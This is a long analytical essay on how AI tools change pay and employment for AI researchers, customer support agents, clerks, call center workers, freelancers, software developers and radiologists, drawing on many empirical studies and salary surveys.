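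Pay may also depend on how visible a researcher is. Employers can't observe research judgment directly, so they rely on signs of it, such as a paper accepted at a leading conference. Two equally able people may get very different offers because only one has such a sign. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer science researchers and found that publishing at AI conferences predicts a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to a university. Signaling would produce this pattern, but so would firms simply hiring people who are good at AI research. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who leave universities for industry publish 65% fewer papers a year, so their later employers may have to rely more on reputation.

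Some stars also manage teams and are paid partly for making other people more productive. Epoch AI expects this part of their pay to grow as researchers direct large numbers of AI agents, and it expects the superstar effect to strengthen as more people use AI. Both predictions depend on good research judgment staying rare. If AI models acquire it, a lab could run as many copies of a good researcher as its computers allow. Computing power would then be the scarce resource, and its owners would receive the premium.

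## Customer support agents: when AI helps the weakest most

Television and large AI models widened the gap between the best workers and the rest, but an AI tool narrowed it in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. A chat took about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

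The tool reads the chat and gives the agent suggested replies and links to technical documents. Its developer built it by further training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. Only agents see the suggestions, and they can ignore them. On average, they followed 38% of them.

The company introduced the tool mainly between the fall of 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions, so members of the same team started months apart, and some agents never got the tool. The economists could therefore compare agents who had it with agents who did not, using the same method as Koenig. They found that the tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 0.30, or 15%, from about 2. On average, agents still solved the same share of problems, and customers were just as satisfied.

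Managers chose which agents got the AI tool first, and they picked agents who were already better than the others. Ignoring this selection gives an estimated productivity gain of 24%. Comparing agents with their own earlier records, and allowing for growing experience, lowers the estimate to 15%.

The weakest fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour with the tool, while the strongest fifth solved no more than before. The best agents also solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems. Agents in their first month gained the most, and those with over a year's experience gained nothing. New agents with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

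### How the best agents' habits spread

If the tool was spreading the habits of top agents, weaker agents should have started to write like them. The economists measured how similar agents' messages were on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity between the strongest and weakest agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61 with the tool. That is a sizable change, since the similarity between an agent's own messages before and after getting the tool was only 0.67. The weaker agents changed their writing more than the stronger ones did, although a change in what customers asked about could also have affected the scores.

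Agents' speed during outages is better evidence that they learned from the tool. Agents who had used it for only a month were hardly faster during an outage than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Outages were rare, so these estimates are imprecise.

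The tool also saved the most time on fairly uncommon problems. It helped less with common ones such as password resets, which even novices know how to handle, and with the rarest ones, because its training data included too few examples of them.

### The reverse of a superstar effect

Skill compression occurs when a tool helps weaker workers more than stronger ones, narrowing the gap between them. It reduces the lead that the singer with the $2 recording was paid for, and eliminates it if the runner-up becomes equally good.

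The top support agents' methods reached more customers because the tool passed them to thousands of colleagues. But the company owns the chats, so the agents can't sell them the way a singer sells a recording. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to pay people for producing good training examples. Top agents came to rely on the suggestions as quickly as everyone else, which could leave later versions of the tool with fewer new solutions to learn from.

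The same thing happens in other work. Autor describes an experiment in which 453 professionals did writing tasks, some of them with ChatGPT. Those who had it finished in 17 minutes instead of 27 and received higher grades, and people who had scored poorly on an earlier task gained the most.

Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, explain compression with a simple model:

output = the worker's own contribution + AI's contribution

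If AI added the same amount to everyone's output, say 0.5 solved problems an hour, an agent who solved 1.4 would gain 36%, and one who solved 3 would gain 17%. But the best support agents gained nothing, so the tool narrowed the gap between agents more than this model predicts. It may mostly have taught weaker agents what the best already knew. Chen and Meng expect AI to widen the gap in work such as legal strategy and medical diagnosis, where it may add more to the judgment of experienced people.

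### More output without more pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay. The agents earn an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour, and managers estimated that bonuses make up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. Some managers thought the tool had raised bonuses, but they warned that companies commonly raise the targets when too many agents meet them.

Suppose the company used a simpler pay scheme of $5 for each solved problem. A weak agent who solves 1.4 problems an hour earns $7, and a strong one who solves 3 earns $15. The tool then raises the weak agent's output to 1.9 problems an hour and leaves the strong agent's unchanged.

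| Pay per solved problem | Weak agent's hourly pay | Strong agent's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 before the tool | $7.00 | $15.00 |
| $5.00 with the tool | $9.50 | $15.00 |
| $4.00 with the tool | $7.60 | $12.00 |
| $3.50 with the tool | $6.65 | $10.50 |

The rate could fall for two reasons. Newcomers become competent in two months instead of eight or more, so the company has more people to choose from. The company also needs about 12% fewer hours of work to handle the same number of problems, by the economists' estimate. The weak agent comes out ahead only if the rate stays above about $3.70, and the strong agent loses from any cut. The rate might not fall if better service led customers to ask for help more often.

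Agents did benefit in other ways. Customers were more polite, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25%. Agents in their first six months were also less likely to quit, though managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay. Replacing an agent in the United States costs $10,000 to $20,000, so the company gains from lower turnover too.

### Bookkeepers and stock clerks

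Accounting software left the expertise to people, while ride-hailing apps replaced it. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) shows how such a difference affects pay and employment by comparing two occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Hourly pay in the table is adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
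| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Bookkeepers and stock clerks both spent much of their time following fixed procedures, which software could take over. For bookkeepers these were the simple tasks, such as recording transactions. Fewer people could do the remaining work of solving problems in the accounts, so there were fewer jobs and they paid better. For stock clerks the procedures were the skilled part. Once scanners and software tracked stock and calculated prices, the job was mostly counting and shelving. Many more people could do that, so employment grew and pay fell.

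The argument depends on the remaining tasks staying together in one job. If employers could split off the simple tasks and give them to lower-paid workers, automating those tasks would not change who qualifies for the rest.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations. They rated a task as more expert if its official description used rarer, more specialized words, and compared the tasks listed for each occupation in 1977 and 2018. Where the remaining and newly added tasks required more expertise, pay rose and employment fell relative to other occupations. Separately, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

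Autor and Thompson accept that the drop in bookkeeping jobs has another plausible explanation. Each clerk became more productive, and businesses may not have needed enough extra bookkeeping to keep them all employed. Stock clerks are stronger evidence because their pay fell even though online shopping increased the demand for warehouse work, which should have raised it.

### Which part of support work does AI take?

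The expert part of support work is diagnosis, and top agents ask more questions before they offer a solution. The 2020 tool helped novices with diagnosis, so it should make the job easier to enter and lower its pay, as scanners did for stock clerks. A chatbot that answers only routine questions should have the opposite effect, leaving fewer agents who handle harder problems for better pay.

Newer AI systems can hold the whole conversation themselves. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares customer service with chess, where teams of a human and a computer briefly beat either one alone, until the programs improved so much that the human added nothing. Autor and Thompson think support work may be going the same way. The chief executive of TaskUs, which runs support centers for other companies, has said AI agents could cut support costs by 25% to 50%.

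If so, the newcomers who gained most from the assistant also stand to lose the most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations, including customer service, fell 16% relative to less exposed occupations.

### Call center jobs since 2023

Employment figures are more consistent with agents being replaced than with the job becoming easier to enter. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) puts worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year over year in each of the eight most recent quarters and in no other quarter since 2009.

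The timing alone would be weak evidence that AI is responsible, since other things changed after the pandemic. But Revelio, a workforce data company, also compared call center employment with other office employment in middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Since then, call center employment has stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing.

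Only about 11% of the workers who leave for other jobs move into better-paid fields such as technical support and software, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half take other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for lower pay.

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by less than 4%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to government figures in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Because 30% to 45% of American call center workers leave each year, employers can shrink a workforce this much without laying anyone off.

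In the Philippines, by contrast, industry employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is fueling the industry's expansion (Rogelberg 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). His explanation would require a price elasticity of demand above one.

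Most of those nine years came before ChatGPT, and the total of 2 million probably includes other outsourced office work, so the figures are weak evidence of AI's effect on call centers. Skill compression could still help explain continued growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant improved the English of agents in the Philippines more than that of agents in the United States. If AI makes workers abroad better substitutes for American ones, jobs can move to the Philippines even as the worldwide total falls.

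The remaining agents' pay would help show which part of the job AI is taking. It should rise if agents keep only the hard cases, and fall if AI does the diagnosis and agents mainly pass on its answers.

### Freelancers with good records

Freelance work shows the effects of AI sooner than regular employment, because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short projects. After ChatGPT appeared, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than freelancers in less affected fields. Designers and illustrators had similar losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out.

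Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary by the same economists, reports that freelancers with the strongest records of reviews, past earnings and skilled work lost more than others in the same occupation. The economists suggest that less experienced freelancers can now use AI to produce work of nearly the same quality, so clients have less reason to pay extra for a reputation. Clients who write the text themselves with ChatGPT would also stop paying that premium.

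These early estimates probably understate the losses. The data end in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and leave out people who had already closed their accounts. Some freelancers may have found work elsewhere, but earlier research suggests that few use several such platforms at once.

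## Software developers: much more code, somewhat more software

The support assistant helped agents with most of their work, whereas AI coding tools mainly speed up one stage of making software, writing the code. Developers save their changes in batches called commits. When a change is ready, its author opens a pull request, a request for colleagues to check the code and merge it into the main program. After many pull requests, the team publishes a release, a numbered version that people can install. AI can now write code for very little money, but people still do much of the work between writing the code and releasing it.

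### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests each of them merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

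Not all of that increase came from AI. The researchers' preferred difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect was a 1.46-fold gain. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The size of the gain is uncertain. In the simplest model, adopting AI raised output by 42% on average. Two methods that compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted gave estimates of 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level.

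The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make gaming the target unlikely, but AI often uses more lines than a person would for the same job, and He and colleagues did not measure what the added code accomplished.

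The company put no limit on AI spending. Its bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from under $2 to about $19 per pull request.

### Why earlier trials found less

Most early experiments gave developers short, self-contained tasks, which they finished 21% to 56% faster with AI. But in METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up.

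He and colleagues suggest both results fit their data. Gains at the company were 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% was not statistically significant. The developers in METR's trial also worked on mature code, and a short trial misses gains that take months of use to appear.

METR has since had trouble repeating its trial. In late 2025 it recruited 57 developers, including ten from the first study (METR 2026). Those ten worked about 18% faster with AI and the newcomers 4% faster, but both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers left out tasks they did not want to do without AI.

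METR then surveyed 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), whose median answers were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers of 2025 had been, reported the smallest gains. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had to make the same program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. No one in the pilot worked without AI, so it measures progress between models, not the total gain from AI.

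### From code to releases

The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), tracks the gain through every stage. It uses records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows output per developer five to seven months after adoption, as a multiple of what it would have been without AI. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while agents write and edit code from instructions.

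| Stage | Autocomplete only | Autocomplete and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

People may adopt a tool just as they are starting a busy period, which would inflate these numbers. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by about 23%. Busy periods can therefore explain only a small part of the increase in commits.

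The release figure is much less certain. It combines a 10% gain from autocomplete in 2022 with a 20% gain from agents in 2025, measured in different groups of developers. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, but the increase was close to zero for users of two other agents.

Company records also show a larger increase in code than in finished work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI at different times. Coding agents raised pull requests by 23%, but completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

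### The arithmetic of a release

Simple arithmetic can explain why so much more code leads to so few more releases. Suppose coding is a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. A release that took one unit of work now takes (1 − s) + s/2.8, so the same people can publish more of them:

releases after ÷ releases before = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / 2.8)

| Coding's share of the work | Increase in releases if coding is 2.8 times as fast | Increase if coding takes no time |
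|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 25% |
| 36% | 30% | 56% |
| 50% | 47% | 100% |
| 80% | 106% | 400% |

The 30% rise in releases is consistent with coding having originally taken about 36% of the time behind each release. If so, even instant coding would have raised releases by only 56%. Coding now takes about 17% of the time per release, so speeding it up further will matter less than speeding up the rest of the work.

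The 36% depends on using commits to measure coding speed. Using lines of code, which rose 17-fold, gives a share of about 24% for the same increase in releases. The formula also assumes that developers move the time they save into the other stages, but Demirer and colleagues' model keeps effort at later stages fixed. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and that effort. Their estimates imply that if AI helped only with writing code, unlimited code would raise releases by about 9%. Agents raise releases by more than that because they also prepare commits and pull requests.

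Counting releases can miss improvements in the software. Pull requests rose 2.5-fold and releases 1.3-fold, so each release may contain nearly twice as many changes as before. These figures don't measure whether the changes are useful or whether more people want the software.

### Checking code, choosing what to build, finding users

At the company that ordered a doubling, total pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

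Chen and Stratton also found that reviews took longer and more often led to revisions after firms adopted agents. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that the success rate of builds (the automated runs that assemble and test new code) has fallen to 70.8%, a five-year low.

This makes human review look like the new bottleneck, but it may soon fail Autor's test of whether anyone would miss the workers. He and his colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undo earlier changes did not rise as human review declined. If that continues, companies will have little reason to pay more for reviewers. But that share does not capture problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody on the team understands.

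Open-source projects have not given up human review to the same extent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 AI-related GitHub repositories. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. The difference disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific users of AI probably account for it.

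There is less evidence about who decides what to build. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised managers' pull requests by 86%, a larger increase than for any other group, though many of the managers had written little code before. This may mean that people who know what they want built no longer need someone else to code it. Demirer told MIT's management school that companies should move staff toward merging, releasing and maintaining software (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity*). Demirer expects AI to help with these steps too, unless they depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

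Users are also scarce. Developers added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new apps did not rise on Google's store either.

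The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before. If an app is already free, cheaper coding can't attract customers by lowering its price. The counts also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which can be valuable with only ten users.

### Crowded tasks and thinly staffed ones

*Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models AI that helps workers without taking over their tasks. In one version, AI tools change which tasks a person with given skills can do, and people move to the tasks that pay best. Output depends most on tasks with few workers, which become bottlenecks. Pay gaps depend on how many workers crowd into the same few tasks.

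An invented software company shows why. It needs people to write code, review it and choose what to build, and its yearly revenue is

revenue = $300,000 × (writers × reviewers × choosers)^(1/3)

A third of the revenue goes to each task, and the people doing that task share it equally.

| Writers, reviewers, choosers | Revenue | Writer's pay | Reviewer's pay | Chooser's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
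| 60, 30, 10 | $7.9 million | $44,000 | $87,000 | $262,000 |
| 80, 30, 10 | $8.7 million | $36,000 | $96,000 | $288,000 |
| 50, 30, 20 | $9.3 million | $62,000 | $104,000 | $155,000 |

In the second row, AI lets twenty newcomers write code. Revenue rises by 10%, but the number of staff rises by 20%, and choosers earn eight times as much as writers, up from six. In the third row, ten of the original writers learn to choose what to build. Revenue rises by 19% without any new staff, and choosers earn only two and a half times as much as writers.

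The formula sets the elasticity of substitution between the three tasks at one. If the true figure is nearer to Demirer and colleagues' estimate, tasks with few workers hold back output even more. Better AI can therefore widen or narrow pay gaps while it raises output, depending on which tasks it lets more people do. Agrawal and colleagues also model a case where using AI takes expertise. When more workers have that expertise, productivity rises more and inequality rises less.

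### Pay by seniority

Studies disagree about whether coding tools help weaker developers most, as the support assistant did with weaker support workers. In Demirer and colleagues' data, coding agents raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active. He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* summarizes a study of about 160,000 developers, published in *Science*, in which beginners used AI most but only experienced programmers became more productive. Activity is not a direct measure of skill, and commit counts do not measure the value of the code.

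Demand has shifted toward senior developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that American software job listings have risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers has fallen 20%. But Chen and Stratton detected no job losses at firms that adopted agents. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, though employment of engineers could have fallen by as much as 13.8%.

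The evidence from advertised pay is less clear. *AI jobs post a median $170,500 a year*, from the job-search company MobiusEngine Jobs, compares American postings from autumn 2026 for engineers who build with AI and for people who work with data.

| Experience required | AI engineering jobs | Data jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | $110,000 | $93,900 | 17% |
| 2 to 5 years | $147,000 | $110,000 | 34% |
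| 5 to 10 years | $173,928 | $143,450 | 21% |
| Over 10 years | $198,925 | $162,050 | 23% |

AI skills bring higher pay at every experience level, but the gap does not grow steadily with experience. That looks more like the shortage that raised pay for junior AI researchers than a premium on senior judgment. The comparison leaves out ordinary software developers, whose median pay was $135,980 in May 2025. It also covers only postings that state a salary, fewer than half of the total.

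British employers also pay more for practical AI skills and want soft skills far less, according to *UK tech salaries are rising, but there's a growing rift* (Woollacott, 2026). If judgment and working with people were already the scarce part of the job, employers would be more likely to favor soft skills.

In a survey by Karat, a company that interviews engineers for employers, 75% of technology leaders said strong engineers are worth at least three times their pay (*AI Is Making Top Engineers More Valuable*, 2026). If so, employers are keeping most of the value, as television stations without a local rival did. Competition for those engineers should then raise their pay, unless employers can't identify them.

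Average pay can also rise when the average includes fewer juniors. וייזברג (2026) reports in *סקר מגלה* that median pay in a survey of 2,900 Israeli technology workers jumped to 40,000 shekels a month, but far fewer respondents were juniors than before. The real increase was only 3%.

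## Radiologists: rising pay in a job AI was expected to end

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans, because software would soon read the images better. The job looked easy to automate because scans are digital and developers can check a program's answers against confirmed diagnoses. A year later a free program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and American regulators have since cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

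HealthManagement (2025) estimates that about 37,500 radiologists practice in the United States, and their pay is rising quickly. The table compares the 2026 pay surveys of Medscape, a medical news site, and Doximity, an online network for doctors. The Medscape figures come from Stempniak's *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*, and the Doximity figures from the Brazilian radiology site RT Medical.

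| | Medscape | Doximity |
|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist's pay | $571,000 | about $610,000 |
| Raise since the previous survey | 9% | 6.6% |
| Raise in the previous survey | about 5% | 7.5% |
| Raises in other specialties | cardiology 10%, ophthalmology 9% | 2% on average for all specialties |

Only about 177 radiologists answered Medscape's survey. If one radiologist's pay typically differs from the average by $200,000, the margin of error on a raise calculated from two such samples is about seven percentage points, so the true raise could be anywhere from 2% to 16%. Doximity's respondents volunteer their figures, and its survey does not adjust for hours, so part of the raise may come from longer hours.

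The American shortage is smaller than these raises suggest. RT Medical reports that the job site RadBoard collected 20,800 job ads over 78 days and found that at least 47% were repeats. Employers took down a quarter of the ads within a week. About 1,470 openings, equal to about 4% of practicing radiologists, had been unfilled for two months or more (Radiology Business, *Best of the Week*, 2026). These were concentrated in a few states. In Nebraska 68% of open ads were more than two months old, compared with 14% in New York. Employers may take down ads without hiring anyone, so the study could understate the shortage. *Navigating the Radiologist Shortage*, from the staffing firm Medicus, cites a median of 188 days to fill a radiologist's post.

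Britain reports a much larger gap. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* counts the equivalent of 4,513 full-time permanent radiologists in the National Health Service (NHS) and estimates that safe care would take 2,313 more, a shortfall of 32%. The College expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030. It campaigns for more posts, and its figures estimate need. Hospitals do not have the money to hire that many people. In 2025, 38% of radiology departments had a hiring freeze, twice the previous year's share. Spending on outside reporting firms, extra sessions and temporary doctors reached £362 million, more than double the 2021 figure.

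### Why cheap reading has not reduced demand

Most radiology software covers only a small part of what a radiologist reads. According to Works in Progress, a typical model looks for one condition in one kind of scan, and about 60% of models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply its training data, because scanners and patients differ.

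Reading images is also only part of the job. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the total included meals, teaching and surgical procedures, so the share for an ordinary diagnostic radiologist is probably higher. The share in the British census is 48%, and much of the remaining time goes to meetings about patients, advice to other doctors and training.

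If AI halved the time British radiologists spend reading scans, it would free 24% of their working time and let them handle about 32% more scans. The number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, has grown by 5.9% a year, so with no new radiologists, that growth would use up the gain in about five years. So far the gain has been much smaller. Three-quarters of British radiology departments use AI, but only one in five report that it has reduced their workload.

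The law also prevents hospitals from using software alone, even where it reads scans accurately. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies imaging software as either assistive or autonomous. With assistive software, a doctor must still read the scan and sign the report. Makers of assistive tools only have to match products already on sale, while makers of autonomous tools must also prove that their software will reject any scan it cannot handle, such as a blurry one. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage, is one of the few autonomous tools to have passed. It is approved only for adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, and it works only on photographs that are sharp enough.

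Liability is another obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Many policies now cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed. IDx-DR's maker gets around this by promising to pay for the program's mistakes. A hospital that buys ordinary radiology software still has to pay a radiologist for every scan, so the software's price has little effect on how many radiologists it needs.

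Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Between 2000 and 2008, as American hospitals made the same change, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60%. Insured patients pay little for a scan, so the change for them was mostly a shorter wait. The median time to report an X-ray for patients leaving emergency departments fell from about 76 hours to 38. A 60% increase in scans would create more work for radiologists if their productivity rose by 27%, but less if it rose by 98%. Scanners also became faster in those years, which may explain part of the increase. This history supports the idea that faster service raises demand, but it doesn't prove that demand always rises enough to protect jobs.

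Economists and radiologists disagree about whether American demand for imaging is still growing. David Cutler, the Harvard economist who was unsure about cost disease in the Chicago Booth poll, argued in 2026 that declining use of imaging had helped prevent a shortage of radiologists (Radiology Business, *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists*). The Neiman Institute, a research group tied to the American College of Radiology, points out that Cutler relied on data ending in 2016, and that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has paid for many more CT and MRI scans since then (Gonzalez 2026, *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*). The institute has an interest in the answer, but longer waits support its position. The time from scan to report rose 110% over ten years, with most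 of the increase in 2022 and 2023 (Hall 2026, *Rising Imaging Volume in Radiology*).

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI can save radiologists' time comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious spots for them.

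Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under double reading. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. In the AI group, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and there were another 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

The increase came mostly from extra cancers found at screening rather than from the 12% decline in interval cancers, which was not statistically significant. Screening can raise its detection rate by finding tumors that would never have caused harm. Still, in the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel judges the benefit real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

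An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Dropping the second reader would save about half, so 44% is close to the largest saving possible while a radiologist still reads every scan. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop.

Other hospitals may not get the same results without further work. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. In the simulation, replacing the second reader with AI reduced reading time by 32% and increased the number of cancers found by 17.7%. When the researchers then connected the system to 12 working sites, it needed new thresholds for flagging a scan.

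### Three explanations for the raises

The Baumol effect alone should raise pay equally in all specialties, since any doctor could leave for better-paid work. But in Doximity's survey, radiologists' raises were more than three times the average for doctors. The average doctor's raise was 2%, less than the 3.4% rise in pay and benefits for all American civilian workers in 2025.

Medscape's figures fit the Baumol explanation better, since cardiologists and ophthalmologists gained as much as radiologists, and emergency doctors, anesthesiologists and orthopedic specialists each gained 8%. But older people need more heart, eye and joint care, so an aging population could produce the same pattern.

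Fees are a second test of cost disease, which should make each reading more expensive. But Medicare's payments to physicians have fallen 33% since 2000 after inflation, according to the chairman of the American College of Radiology's board (Radiology Business' *ACR says Medicare physician payments are unsustainable, urges congressional action*). A doctor paid only at those rates would have to do about 50% more work to earn the same after inflation. Radiologists have been doing more work, which a string quartet cannot do in the same hours to make up for a lower fee. AuntMinnie's *Attrition isn't to blame for radiologist shortage in US* reports that radiologists' average workload rose 14% between 2015 and 2019, while that of most other specialties fell.

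Another possibility is that AI has made radiologists a more valuable bottleneck. In *Radiologists need to be realistic about the job market* (KevinMD, 2024), a radiologist calls the specialty "the bottleneck for all inpatient care". Hospitals collect a separate fee for taking each scan, and patients may wait longer for treatment if nobody has read their scans. Hospitals can therefore afford to pay a radiologist more than the fee for the reading.

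There is little sign that AI created this bottleneck. If it had, radiologists should be finishing scans faster, and raises should be largest where AI helps most. Instead, reports take longer, and the largest raise in any specialty in Doximity's data, 10.8%, went to interventional radiologists, who use live images to guide needles and catheters through the body. Software that reads scans does little of that work. By a 2024 estimate, only 48% of radiologists used AI, and 82.4% of the 4,333 American job ads in Carey's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* do not mention it. The number of radiologists has also grown, which does not fit Autor and Thompson's account of expertise, in which software that removes the simple tasks raises pay while reducing employment.

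Restricted supply explains more of the rise in pay. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025, but 961 applicants for diagnostic radiology did not get one, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). In Britain, 11 doctors apply for each post. Training positions in the United States grew 33% between 2010 and 2022, but the number of practicing radiologists grew only 12% (AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*), partly because the share who quit practice each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, as the American College of Radiology reports. Meanwhile, the number of people aged 65 and over, who account for about 30% of imaging, is growing.

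This explanation has two problems. A federal forecast puts the supply of radiologists at 90% of what the country will need in 2038, slightly better than the 88% for all physicians, so a general shortage of doctors cannot explain why radiologists are getting larger raises than other doctors. RadBoard also found that the hardest jobs to fill pay about $550,000, compared with $725,000 in states where jobs fill quickly, whereas the hardest jobs to fill should pay the most if scarcity set pay everywhere.

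Remote work may explain both the rising pay and the unfilled jobs. A radiologist can read scans from anywhere with a good connection, so hospitals across the country can bid for the same person, which they cannot do for a surgeon. The best-funded employers raise their offers, and the others keep advertising. Radiologists would then resemble the ten fully booked judges of the $100 report, whose pay depends on how much the richest clients will bid, not on how many clients go without.

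### What would reverse the raises

More training places would lower pay slowly, because a British radiologist takes almost six years to train after choosing the specialty. Approving software that reads scans without a doctor's signature could lower pay much faster, but only if insurers covered its mistakes and public and private health plans paid for its readings.

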